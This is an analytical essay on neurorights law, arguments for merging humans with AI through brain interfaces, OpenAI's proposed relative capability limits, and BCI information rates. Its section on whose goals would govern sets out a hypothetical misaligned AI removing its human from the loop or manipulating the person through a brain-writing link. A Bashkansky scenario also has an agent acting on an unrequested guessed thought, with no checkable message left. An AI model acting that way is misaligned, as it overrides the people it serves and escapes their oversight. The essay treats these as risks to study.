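# Neurorights Law and Proposals to Merge Humans with AI

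## Brain-computer interfaces and the idea of neurorights

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity and turns it into commands or text, stimulates the brain, or does both. Its best-known uses are medical, such as letting a person with paralysis move a cursor. Some technologists want to connect healthy brains to AI systems, permanently and at high bandwidth, so that the two work as one agent. Advocates of this idea, called merger, present it as a way for people to keep pace with advanced AI and stay in control of it.

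Meanwhile, laws and international guidance have been developed to cover the brain and the data that devices collect from it. Their central idea is the neuroright, a proposed or enacted right that protects the brain and mind against misuse of neurotechnology. Whether merging humans with AI would be lawful, and on what terms, depends largely on these laws. In one imagined case that involves both merging and neurorights, a worker wears a headband that decodes thoughts and sends them to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, and the agents act on them.

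### How a signal becomes an action

*Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017) begins with an imagined paralysed man who controls a robotic arm through a chip in his brain. When he mentally rehearses a movement, neurons fire, and electrodes pick up their electrical activity and send it to a computer. Software called a decoder, now usually a neural network, turns that activity into a command that moves the arm. Engineers have trained the decoder on the man's mental rehearsals so that it can match patterns of activity to movements. The man sees where the arm went and corrects it with another thought, completing a feedback loop.

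Later in the story, the robotic hand crushes a cup and hurts a research assistant. The man had felt frustrated with the team, and he wonders whether his frustration played a part. He cannot tell by introspection, because the arm's movement depended on the decoder as well as on his intention. Yuste and Goering add that if devices use something like auto-complete to speed up going from intention to action, people could end up doing things that they struggle to claim as their own.

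The headband follows the same path, except that its sensors rest on the scalp and its output goes to AI agents instead of an arm.

A brain decoder estimates which of several possibilities best fits a recording of brain activity, rather than finding finished sentences in the brain. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, describe an experiment in which volunteers secretly chose to add or subtract two numbers and held the choice in mind for a few seconds. Researchers could identify the choice from brain activity during that pause with 70% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. The UN Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee of experts wrote in *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024) that mind-reading in the full sense was not yet possible. But the Committee was worried that researchers were already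 using brain recordings to infer emotions, memories, inner speech and intentions.

Recording and interpreting brain activity is commonly called reading, and changing it by stimulation is called writing. Both can be done with implants or non-invasive devices. Implants are more precise but require surgery.

*It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (Yuste, Genser and Herrmann, 2021) describes a person with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis who could no longer speak or move, but who used an implant that reads brain activity to send e-mails and shop online with an ordinary tablet. The standard example of an implant that writes to the brain is the deep brain stimulator, which surgeons have used for decades to relieve the symptoms of Parkinson's disease. Headbands can read brain activity from outside the skull using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through the scalp.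 Non-invasive devices can also write to the brain by sending a weak current or a magnetic pulse through the skull, but they are hard to aim at a precise area. A summary that three national commissions for UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, issued in January 2026 describes EEG headbands that measure brain activity and can also influence it, for instance to improve concentration or regulate sleep.

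A device's position also affects which rules apply. Implants fall under medical regulation because they need surgery. Headbands that do similar work often count as consumer goods, and Yuste and colleagues point out that most countries did not write their consumer rules with brain data in mind. So the worker's headband may reach the market with far less scrutiny than an implant.

### Two lists of rights

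The legal debate is older than the current devices. In the early 2000s, the American writers Richard Glen Boire and Wrye Sententia proposed the idea of cognitive liberty. Sententia defined it as a right to control "one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process", a definition Marcello Ienca quotes in his history *On Neurorights*. Both writers considered it a fundamental right and were mainly concerned with the power of the state. Two publications in 2017 developed the idea into something closer to a programme.

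The first came from the ethicist Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno. They took genetics as their precedent. When genetic testing spread in the 1990s, international bodies adapted old rights to it and recognised at least one new one, the right not to know one's own genetic information. Ienca and Andorno expected neuroscience to have the same effect, and proposed four rights.

The first of Ienca and Andorno's four rights is cognitive liberty. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz had divided it into a right to use neurotechnology and a right to refuse it, and they deliberately adopted only the right to refuse. Mental privacy protects people against illegitimate access to information about their brains and against its spread, including information they produce without knowing it. Their paper defines mental integrity narrowly, so that an action threatens it only if it directly manipulates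 neural signals, lacks informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. Psychological continuity covers cases outside that definition, in which a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices are changed without their agreement but perhaps without identifiable harm. *Consent in flux*, a recent paper on consent to BCIs, keeps all four rights but drops the condition of harm, and describes mental integrity as protection against alterations of mental states without consent.

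The second publication was the *Nature* commentary by Yuste and Goering that opens with the robotic arm. They wrote for the Morningside Group of neuroscientists, ethicists and AI engineers, which included people from Google and from Kernel, a company that builds brain devices. The commentary names four areas of concern: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. It does not contain a list of five neurorights, though it is often cited as the origin of one, and it uses the word "neurorights" only for identity and agency. The group foresaw an arms race in enhancement, especially among militaries, and wanted national and international guidelines limiting which augmenting technologies people may use and in what settings.

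The group proposed the five rights later. Asher-Schapiro (2020) had reported the proposal for the Thomson Reuters Foundation by December 2020, and Yuste and colleagues set out the rights the following year. Augmentation had earlier been listed as a danger, but by then fair access to it was listed as a right.

| What the right concerns | Ienca and Andorno | Yuste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for oneself | Cognitive liberty: refusing coercive uses of neurotechnology | Agency: freedom of thought and the free will to choose one's actions |
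| Information about the mind | Mental privacy | Mental privacy |
| Changes to brain or self | Mental integrity; psychological continuity | Identity: control over one's physical and mental integrity |
| Enhancement | No right | Fair access to mental augmentation |
| Algorithms | No right | Protection from algorithmic bias |

The fourth row matters most for merger. Ienca and Andorno's rights are all protective, whereas the later list contains one that an advocate of merger could cite in its favour, though it offers only limited support. As Yuste and colleagues word it, the right is about distributing the benefits of augmentation justly in the population. This wording applies once augmentation is available and gives little guidance on whether it should be. When Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, restated the five aims in *Foundations and principles for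 the regulation of neurotechnologies* (2025), the corresponding item was equitable access to neurotechnologies, with no mention of augmentation. Giving every Parkinson's patient access to a cheap deep brain stimulator would largely satisfy that aim.

People define "neuroright" in different ways. Brian Nougrères defines neurorights as a category of human rights. *Neurorights*, a comparative study of the Brazilian debate, uses a broader definition that goes back to Ienca and includes ethical and social principles as well as legal ones. Under that definition, a principle proposed only in an ethics paper can count as a neuroright.

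### What binds a state

A proposed right becomes law when a legislature puts it into a constitution or statute, a court recognises it in a ruling, or states write it into a treaty and join that treaty. Chile has amended its constitution to protect mental privacy and integrity, and a few legislatures have passed statutes. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty with 173 member countries when Yuste and colleagues wrote, protects privacy and freedom of thought in general terms. Nearly all the international texts that deal with neurotechnology by name are declarations, guidelines, expert reports and recommendations, which set out what states ought to do but which no court can enforce as they stand.

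UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology is the most prominent of them. Delegates of the organisation's 194 member states adopted it in Samarkand in November 2025, after two years of drafting and negotiation. In *Mind over machine*, written for the UN's news service, Lennon described it as non-binding guidance on which states can base national policies. Other descriptions make it look like a statute. In the UNESCO commissions' summary, member states "shall" do various things and the Recommendation "prohibits" coercion to use neurotechnology. Smedley (2025), writing for the British commission, says that on 12 November it "entered into force", a phrase that lawyers mostly use for treaties and legislation.

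UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (2022) sets out member states' obligations. Under Article IV, the General Conference adopts conventions by a two-thirds majority and recommendations by a simple majority. Member states must submit either kind of text to their competent national authorities within a year of the end of the session. For the neurotechnology Recommendation, that deadline passed in November 2026. States also report to UNESCO on the action they have taken, and the General Conference considers the reports. A government can therefore meet these requirements by submitting the text to the right ministry and reporting that it changed nothing. The constitution also forbids UNESCO to intervene in essentially domestic matters. UNESCO cannot fine the maker of the headband, and the worker who wears it cannot sue based on the Recommendation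 alone.

Lawyers at the firm Covington, writing on Inside Privacy, expect that it could still become a starting point for binding legislation, or that regulators could cite it as persuasive authority when they enforce existing privacy law such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They note that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics helped inspire the EU's AI Act, which is binding. This is only one precedent, but it shows that a nonbinding recommendation can influence binding law.

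The Special Rapporteur's work is also non-binding, and it goes well beyond existing law. Brian Nougrères proposes principles for a model law that each country could adapt, including free, informed and specific consent before anyone collects neural data, the information that devices obtain by measuring the nervous system. Her 2025 report also summarises a stricter proposal she made earlier, as a suggested update to a set of UN guidelines from 1990. That proposal would allow neural data to be processed only for health care and for research aimed at relieving suffering or improving health. It would make the headband unlawful even if the worker had consented, because the headband's purpose is to get work done.

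### Whether new rights are needed

Many lawyers doubt that any of this calls for new rights. The Covenant already protects privacy and freedom of thought, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights already protects physical and mental integrity. Under current law, secretly scanning someone's brain invades their privacy, and forcibly stimulating it violates their bodily integrity. These lawyers think courts and UN bodies should read existing rights broadly and add practical standards for applying them. Bublitz is the best-known defender of this view. In *Novel Neurorights* he also criticizes the NeuroRights Initiative, the advocacy group behind the five rights, for publishing only brief statements on its website and in interviews while advising politicians on changing the law. He argues that if the group wants rights in the strict legal sense, lawyers should judge its proposals by the standards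 for such rights.

Another worry is rights inflation, in which people take all human rights less seriously because every desirable thing has become one. Ienca and Andorno acknowledge this danger and cite a test from the international lawyer Philip Alston. Among other things, a new right must be precise, be capable of winning wide international agreement, and not merely repeat existing law. They believe that their four rights pass. Precision seems the hardest part of the test for both lists, since a right to "identity" or "psychological continuity" gives a judge little guidance.

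Yuste and colleagues, who defend new rights, reply that the UN's official commentary on the Covenant's privacy article does not discuss the privacy of thoughts, and its commentary on freedom of thought does not mention technological coercion. This is weak evidence of a gap, because courts routinely apply old rights to inventions the drafters never imagined, and they can do so even if the commentary doesn't address the issue.

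Ienca and Andorno concede that existing privacy law could in principle cover data from the brain. But they argue that privacy law depends on people being able to decide what to disclose, as they do when they choose whom to give a phone number. Devices can record brain signals that people don't voluntarily control, and the information is hard to separate from the neural activity that produces it. Protection would therefore have to start with the neural activity itself. For example, a worker who uses the headband to send one instruction may also transmit signs of boredom or the first signs of an illness.

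Freedom of thought seems to be the existing right that protects the mind itself. It is also absolute, meaning that no public interest can justify interfering with it. Critics of neurorights therefore have a serious argument that a new right with exceptions could end up protecting the mind less than this one does. Ienca and Andorno, for example, treat mental privacy as a relative right, open to exceptions, and see a case for compulsory brain scans under a court warrant when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime. The UN Human Rights Council's Advisory Committee was concerned about this kind of risk when it warned that new standards must not dilute existing protection.

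But the best reply to the view that existing rights suffice is that even an absolute right protects little until someone decides what violates it. The Committee found that states and courts have hardly applied freedom of thought, so its content remains undeveloped. Nobody has settled which influences on a mind through an electrode are impermissible. Once both sides accept this, their remaining disagreement is largely about the form the protection should take. The Committee took a position between them. It used the vocabulary of neurorights, naming cognitive freedom, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity as four areas in which existing rights could develop, and recommended a non-binding set of guiding principles as the first step.

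Interpreting existing rights broadly may not create a right to merge with AI. Many proponents of cognitive liberty want a right to alter one's own mind and to choose how, but the Committee noted that international human rights law does not currently grant one. A generous reading of privacy, freedom of thought and bodily integrity would give the worker good grounds for refusing the headband, but would not entitle anyone to have one.

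## The argument that people should merge with AI

Most people who argue for merger start with a forecast about AI and offer brain interfaces as the remedy. Elon Musk, who founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, explained his version to the blogger Tim Urban in 2017. Urban's long essay about their conversations, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* on Wait But Why, is still the text that supporters and critics go back to. Sam Altman, now the chief executive of OpenAI, published a much shorter case the same year in *The Merge*, where he called merging "probably our best-case scenario" in a world that was going to build superhuman AI.

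Musk combines three claims, and Altman shares at least two of them. It helps to assess them separately, because evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### What merging would achieve

One argument for merging is that merged people could keep pace with AI. Musk told Wait But Why that people will either fall behind and live "like a pet" or find a way to merge. He added that ending up as a house cat would be a good outcome. In a November 2018 television interview, written up as Axios' *Elon Musk*, he compared unaided humans to gorillas and chimpanzees, which smarter humans had pushed into small parts of the Earth. Altman describes falling behind as humanity becoming the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", after the small program that starts a computer and hands over to a bigger one, and then fading into a side branch of evolution.

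In AI research, alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. The alignment argument for merging is that a merged AI would no longer be a separate agent whose goals could conflict with its user's. Musk argued that the more an AI is "other", the more likely it is to turn on people, and that with a tight enough connection "it would be you". Altman argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so he wanted "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else".

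The distribution claim is that widespread merging with AI would prevent a small group from monopolising it. Musk feared such a monopoly as well as AI escaping everyone's control. He told Urban that if everyone who wanted an AI extension could have one, "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" would decide about the future together. He and Urban compare this to a planet full of Supermen, who would keep each other in check, whereas a single Superman would be dangerous. Musk told Axios that the aim was a "democratization of intelligence" that would stop governments and large corporations from monopolising it.

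One of these claims can be true while another is false. A worker might get twice as much done with a headband while the AI it connected to had goals of its own. A single billionaire might merge with a perfectly obedient AI, which would satisfy competitiveness and alignment for one person but leave power highly concentrated. Power over AI could also spread widely without any brain interface. Urban describes the founding of OpenAI as an attempt to achieve this. In his account, Musk and Altman wanted a lab that published its discoveries, so that when someone first built very powerful AI, thousands of others would be close behind. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* still calls the safer future one "where power is broadly distributed", and describes getting there by sharing the benefits of AI as widely as possible.

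Altman has since helped to found Merge Labs, which is developing brain interfaces that combine biology, devices and AI. The company wants these interfaces to carry far more information per second. Its other founders are the researchers Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman and the entrepreneurs Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig. Altman takes part in a personal capacity, but OpenAI is also an investor. OpenAI's January announcement, *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), doesn't mention the dangers of AI. It argues that technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want, and that brain interfaces will let anyone "seamlessly interact with AI". That may well be right, but it is an argument for a more convenient way to use computers, and it gives no reason to think that humanity's future depends on brain interfaces.

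### The headband at work

*Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes the worker with the headband in detail. Naomi Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 to join Conduit, a start-up that trains AI models to turn brain recordings made without surgery into text. In the post, Bashkansky imagines using the product in 2027, 2030 and 2035, and calls these scenes "optimistic but highly plausible".

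In the 2027 scene, the worker puts on the band at nine in the morning and reviews an AI coding agent's work from the past day. The worker finds the labels on a plot confusing and a paragraph annoying to read, and is curious about some symbols in the equations, but puts none of this into words. Conduit's decoder combines these vague reactions with what it has learned about language and about what this person might say, and writes clear requests to relabel the plot, rewrite the paragraph and explain the equations. Auto-send is on, so the text goes straight to the agent every ten seconds or so, and the agent hands each task to a subagent.

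Later the worker makes coffee and thinks for a moment about tomorrow's lunch with a job candidate. The agent receives this thought too. It decides that one of the company's plots should be up to date before the lunch, and starts another subagent to update it. The worker didn't ask for this. The agent acted on a guess about what the worker would want, and in the story the guess was good.

In this account, by 2030 AI companies train their models to accept Conduit's latent representations, the lists of numbers its network uses to encode brain activity before turning it into words. Workers can now send thoughts to the AI without converting them to text, including mental images that would be hard to describe. But there is no longer a written message that someone could check, as there was in 2027. Meanwhile, Conduit has started work on implants and on writing to the brain. By 2035 the connection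 runs both ways, and the AI feels like "a sixth sense and another limb". Bashkansky borrows the title of this last scene from Musk, describing the AI as no longer "other".

### Five premises

At its strongest, the argument for merging combines all three claims:

1. AI will far exceed the abilities of unaided people.
2. A brain interface can close enough of the gap for people to keep a real part in decisions.
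3. It can do so in time, before AI has left people behind.
4. The person's goals will govern the joint system.
5. Enough people will join to keep power widely spread.

If all five premises hold, merging looks like a good way for people to stay in control of their future. Competitiveness depends on premises 1 to 3, alignment on premise 4 and distribution on premise 5. If each premise has a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, all five have about a 17% chance of being true together. A good case for one premise therefore gives only limited support to the whole argument, though this doesn't refute it, since a partial success might still be worth having.

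### How far ahead AI will get

Musk told Urban that AI is "obviously going to surpass human intelligence by a lot". *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) reports his later claim that biological intelligence will soon make up less than 1% of all the intelligence on Earth. Parts of the forecast have already come true. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) mentions in passing that an AI system has solved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that had been open since 1859.

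One objection to the premise that AI will get far ahead of people is that this is a choice, because people build these systems and could agree to stop short. That objection is better than claiming AI can't get far ahead, which would be hard to argue now. In 2015 Musk told Urban, "we shouldn't build it", but by 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect and that he should help develop AI well. Altman wrote the same year that the process "probably cannot be stopped".

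Dean Ball gives a reason for this fatalism in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Limiting AI would take unprecedented government surveillance and coercion, so he suspects that society will accept the risks instead, and he believes that people will need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their grasp on the world. He may be right about how hard limits would be, but merging would hardly avoid politics. Altman ended his own post by saying that the merge needs worldwide coordination, and if governments can coordinate on that, it's unclear why they couldn't coordinate on limits.

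### Whether an interface can close the gap

Urban questioned the second premise, telling Musk that even with a perfect interface, a computer would still think vastly faster than a person. Musk agreed that more bandwidth wouldn't solve everything, but said it was "directionally correct" and asked why anyone would go in another direction.

niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, gives the most careful answer to that question. The pseudonymous author, who disclaims any expertise in neuroscience or alignment, collected arguments on both sides. The objection that weighed most with niplav is that merging, on most proposals, is only faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already give an AI feedback, inspect its workings and correct it. A person with an interface could do the same things more quickly, so the gain is a constant factor. If the interface makes someone twice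 as good at supervising an AI, the gain is gone once the AI becomes twice as capable.

Suppose an interface multiplies a person's abilities by *k*, and AI capability doubles every *T* months. The person's gain relative to AI is gone after *T* × log₂*k* months. If the interface doubles their abilities, the gain lasts one doubling time. If it multiplies them by ten, the gain lasts about 3.3 doubling times, or three years and four months if AI capability doubles every year. Treating capability as a single number is crude, but steady exponential growth offsets any one-off gain in the same way. How large the gain could be depends on how much information a brain can send and receive.

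In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander expects that people joined to AI will eventually add nothing to what the AI can do alone, as happened in chess. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and chess engines could beat engines alone. Then the engines improved, and the human stopped adding anything. Alexander also distinguishes a brain interface from a merger. An interface might let someone add 7 and 5 by thinking about it, which is not much better than holding a calculator. A true merger would mean rewiring every part of the brain, until it was unclear in what sense the brain still belonged to the person.

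Luke Muehlhauser has cited the second chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) against Musk's claim that Neuralink would help with alignment. As niplav points out, the chapter considers brain interfaces as a route to superintelligence and gives reasons to doubt that the route would work. It isn't specifically about whether a merged system would have the right goals, so it counts against premise 2 but doesn't affect premise 4.

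The supporter's best reply is that chess is a bad model for most of life. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, so a human teammate can contribute only skill. In the headband case, the worker contributes the purpose of the work. Improving the agent would not reveal which plot the worker wants to show to colleagues. This seems right, so a person could keep a useful role without keeping pace with the AI. But this defense of merger gives up most of the claim that it would keep people competitive with AI. The person now only directs the AI, so the case for merger depends on whether that direction works. Competition could eliminate even that role, because a company whose agents didn't wait for human direction might move faster than one whose agents did.

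niplav does see real benefits. People might hold eleven items in mind instead of seven, look up facts in the middle of a conversation, or send a colleague a complicated mental model without having to explain it. After writing the essay, niplav raised the estimated value of interface research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5, but still thought that work on understanding the insides of neural networks was the better investment. That answers Musk's question. Another direction may do more good for the same effort.

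### Whether it can happen in time

Musk told Urban in 2017 that people without disabilities might be using brain interfaces in eight to ten years (2025 to 2027), depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked for patients. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* replied the same month that this was "not going to happen". Ramez Naam, a technology writer whom Urban also interviewed, thought fifty years might pass before people began getting implants for reasons other than disability, and mass adoption would take longer still.

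Headbands make the early dates easier to meet because they don't require surgery. But even in the optimistic version, the deeper connection comes late, with Bashkansky placing the two-way link in 2035. According to Torres, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within five years of mid-2026. If both forecasts are right, superintelligence will arrive several years before the merger that was supposed to help people keep up with it. Alexander similarly thinks that by the time mergers are possible at all, humans will no longer be able to add anything.

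Supporters can answer that AI will speed up brain research too, and OpenAI says AI will do this at Merge Labs. But AI also speeds up AI research, and the interfaces would too. The worker in Bashkansky's story is an AI researcher who uses the headband to direct experiments on a new neural network. niplav argues that people who make AI more capable would have the same devices as people who make it safer, so the devices would give neither side a lead.

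Musk saw that timing was crucial, and told Wait But Why that he didn't want digital superintelligence to develop "too far" before a merged interface existed. Nothing Neuralink or Conduit builds can ensure that the interface comes first, so someone would have to slow AI down.

### Whose goals would govern

Musk supports the fourth premise with an analogy. A merged AI would relate to the cortex, the part of the brain that does most deliberate thinking, as the cortex relates to the limbic system, which handles feelings and urges. People say "I'm hungry" rather than "my limbic system is hungry". In the same way, Urban explains, someone whose AI solved a problem would say "I got it", and a disagreement with the AI would feel like being in two minds.

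The analogy is less comforting than it sounds, because it puts the AI in the position of the cortex and the person's own cortex in the position of the limbic system, the older and less clever layer. The cortex often overrules that layer, for instance when somebody sticks to a diet. niplav makes a different objection, that the brain's layers are not well described as rival optimisers, one smarter than the other and pursuing different goals, whereas a person joined to a misaligned AI would fit that description exactly.

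A feeling of unity with an AI would not settle the matter either. Someone who felt an AI's idea as their own would be no better at tracing its source by introspection than the paralysed man with the robotic arm. One night Urban himself grasped the thought that the AI would be him, but he lost it the next day when he tried to explain it to a friend.

niplav's main argument here is about incentives. Suppose that an AI is a maximiser, a system that always chooses whatever best serves its goal, and that its goal differs from the person's. A person who can change its plans is then an obstacle, so the AI has a reason to remove the person from the loop. If the link can also write to the brain, the AI has a new way to manipulate the person instead, and human brains did not evolve to resist attack at the level of neurons. Merging would therefore help only if the AI already shared the person's goals.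 In that case most of the work of alignment would be done before anyone put on a headband.

This argument depends on the AI being a maximiser, which niplav assumes for lack of a good mathematical description of anything else. Today's coding agents may not be maximisers. But a supporter of merging who rejects the assumption still has to explain why a faster connection would bring the AI's goals into line with the person's. Neither Musk nor Altman explains this. Altman hopes for "one team" whose members care about each other, but he does not say how to achieve it.

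A more modest version of the claim holds up better. Much of alignment is finding out what people want, and brain recordings might help with that. An AI could present someone with several possible outcomes and learn from the person's reactions which one was best. The headband already does a little of this, since the worker's annoyance at a paragraph is fuller feedback than a click on a thumbs-down button. A person with an interface might also follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and notice when it went wrong. But this is an argument for recording brain activity to train and check AI systems, and volunteers in a laboratory could supply the recordings without anyone needing a permanent connection.

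### Who would join

Alexander remarks that surgeons could implant swords and guns in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. People have never merged with their tools, and he thinks they won't merge with AI by default. A few eccentric rich people might try it in the distant future, which would leave them slightly less far behind than everyone else. Bashkansky partly agrees, writing that "few people want a chip in their brain", and Conduit's answer is a band that people can take off at night. *The Merge We're Not Ready For*, an essay published in August 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, calls the "assumption of scale" a curious feature of how people talk about merging. Altman makes this assumption in his post, writing about what "we" will become without saying how billions of people would come to take part.

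Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, asks whether poor people and billionaires alike would be able to merge with AI, and answers "obviously not", because the rich want to separate themselves from everybody else. This is more of an accusation than an argument, and a company that sells headbands makes money by selling a lot of them. Torres is also writing mainly about a more extreme merger, in which people upload their minds to computers and leave their bodies behind. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love that, but the case for a brain interface doesn't require it.

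A stronger reason for doubt is that owning a device is different from having power over it. In Bashkansky's 2030, the thoughts of everyone who wears a band go through one company's encoder and into models that a handful of AI companies train. Billions of people could join such a system while a few firms kept control of it. Musk's billions of symbiotes would share in decisions only if they also controlled the AI they were joined to, and an interface alone doesn't give them that control. Musk's phrase "everyone who wants to" also doesn't address whether people would join freely or because they couldn't otherwise keep a job.

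Some writers say the merge has already begun. Musk told Axios that phones and computers already form a "digital tertiary layer" on people's minds. Altman wrote that the merge had begun a few years earlier and might take the form of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Torres agrees, with alarm, that it has begun, and cites a survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI for companionship. Torres also says some students hand over so much of their thinking to AI that losing it would be like a reversible brain injury.

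If using a phone counts as merging, the fifth premise is clearly true, but Altman's own examples of the merge cast doubt on the fourth. He cites phones that "control us", feeds that determine how people feel and search engines that decide what they think, and he admits that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. In those cases the connection became close, but the user's goals did not govern. An advocate who uses the loose meaning of "merge" to show that everyone will join can't then use the strict meaning to show that joining is safe.

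### Limits on AI relative to people

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on a ceiling on AI capabilities. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes keeping people in control as "the reason to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". In 2017, by contrast, Altman thought the process probably could not be stopped.

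The proposal would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that change over time, and would require companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new threshold of capability. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and says that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. The post doesn't say where that threshold should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen if one didn't. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying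 there are no limits".

The words that matter for the merger argument are those about human abilities. The two principles don't mention brain interfaces. Neither does Altman's statement on X, quoted by Landymore, that the limits can increase "as human capabilities grow". Human capabilities could also grow through better schools, medicine or ordinary software. Altman co-founded a company that is developing brain interfaces, so he could gain from a rule that rewarded augmentation, but nothing in the principles shows that he had this in mind.

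Still, a relative limit would give augmentation a new purpose. Under the simplest rule, AI may be at most three times as capable as people. If people score 1, AI may reach 3, and if interfaces then raise people to 2, AI may reach 6. Improving people would become, like improving safety, a way to earn permission to build stronger AI, so AI companies would have a reason to pay for it. The rule would also fix the problem with the third premise, because AI could not pass the limit until people improved, and interfaces would no longer have to advance faster than AI.

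But the people in this example don't catch up. They become twice as capable, while the distance between them and the AI grows from 2 to 4. A rule that fixed the distance instead of the ratio would keep it at 2. So a relative limit could keep people from falling further behind in proportion, while the AI they had to control became harder to understand in absolute terms. OpenAI seems aware of this danger. Its post warns that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

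Human capability would be difficult to measure. Perplexity is a useful measure for language models, but a headband that made someone better at directing agents wouldn't necessarily make them better at predicting text. Testing whether people can still monitor the models is more promising, since an interface that helped someone follow an AI's reasoning would directly improve their result, provided their judgement stayed independent of the AI.

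Regulators would also have to decide whose abilities to measure. A few thousand people with excellent implants would not change a limit based on the average person, but they could raise one based on the most capable overseers available. The higher limit would apply to everyone, so a worker who had refused the headband would have to live with AI that only people who wear one could supervise.

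## How much information a brain interface can carry

Musk's case for Neuralink rests on bandwidth. He has said, "You just can't communicate through your fingers. It's just too slow." Zheng and Meister (2024), two neuroscientists at Caltech, quote the remark in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and argue that the bottleneck is thinking, not fingers. Connecting the brain directly to a computer could bring large gains if Musk is right, but if they are right, even a perfect connection would bring only small ones.

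### Bits per second

Engineers measure information in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of N equally likely options conveys log₂N bits. A BCI sometimes picks the wrong option, and the standard formula subtracts something for that. If the device picks the option the user meant with probability P, each selection conveys on average

B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)] bits.

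For a screen with 40 keys and a device that is right 90% of the time, the first term is 5.32 bits, which is what a flawless device would convey. The other two terms are −0.14 and −0.86, which represent the remaining doubt about which key the user meant. The total is about 4.3 bits, so getting one selection in ten wrong reduces the information conveyed by nearly a fifth. If the device picked keys at random, the formula would give zero. Dividing B by the time per selection gives the information rate, which is about 2.2 bits per second for one selection every two seconds.

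The formula assumes that every option is equally likely and that mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options. Ordinary text falls far short of the first assumption because people can often guess the next letter. Zheng and Meister estimate that English carries only about one bit per character. If the user makes no errors, the formula gives 5.3 bits per press on the 40-key screen, but each press carries only about one bit when the user is spelling out English. Two devices with the same advertised bit rate may allow very different writing speeds.

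### What current devices achieve

By January 2026, 21 people had Neuralink's implant, which lets people with paralysis control a computer. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits per second and that several Neuralink participants had exceeded that range, one within his first week. Neuralink's typing speed of 40 words a minute comes to only 3.3 bits per second, assuming five characters a word and one bit a character.

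Speech implants are faster. They record brain activity while a person tries to speak, and a decoder turns it into text or sound. Neuralink released the first results of its speech study, VOICE, in October 2026. One participant reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and an error in about one word out of 17 (5.8%), according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). Neuralink hasn't said whether the participant was copying set sentences. Researchers can score the decoder against a set sentence, but in conversation only the speaker knows what they meant. Paradromics (2026), a rival company, announced in September that its first participant had gone beyond copying and had talked with her grandchildren on the phone in her own words.

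The best evidence that speech implants work in daily life comes from the University of California, Davis, where a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) used one independently for two years (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). Researchers there have also turned brain signals directly into a voice with a 10-millisecond delay. According to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026), listeners could understand 94% of the words after the team reanalysed the recordings, and a trained singer who had lost her voice sang a scale. Outside experts still wanted to see real-time tests.

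Another implant decodes attempted finger movements on an ordinary keyboard layout. Two people with paralysis tested it, and the abstract of *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing* (March 2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute. The word error rate at that speed was 1.6%, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). The participants used the device at home and needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate it.

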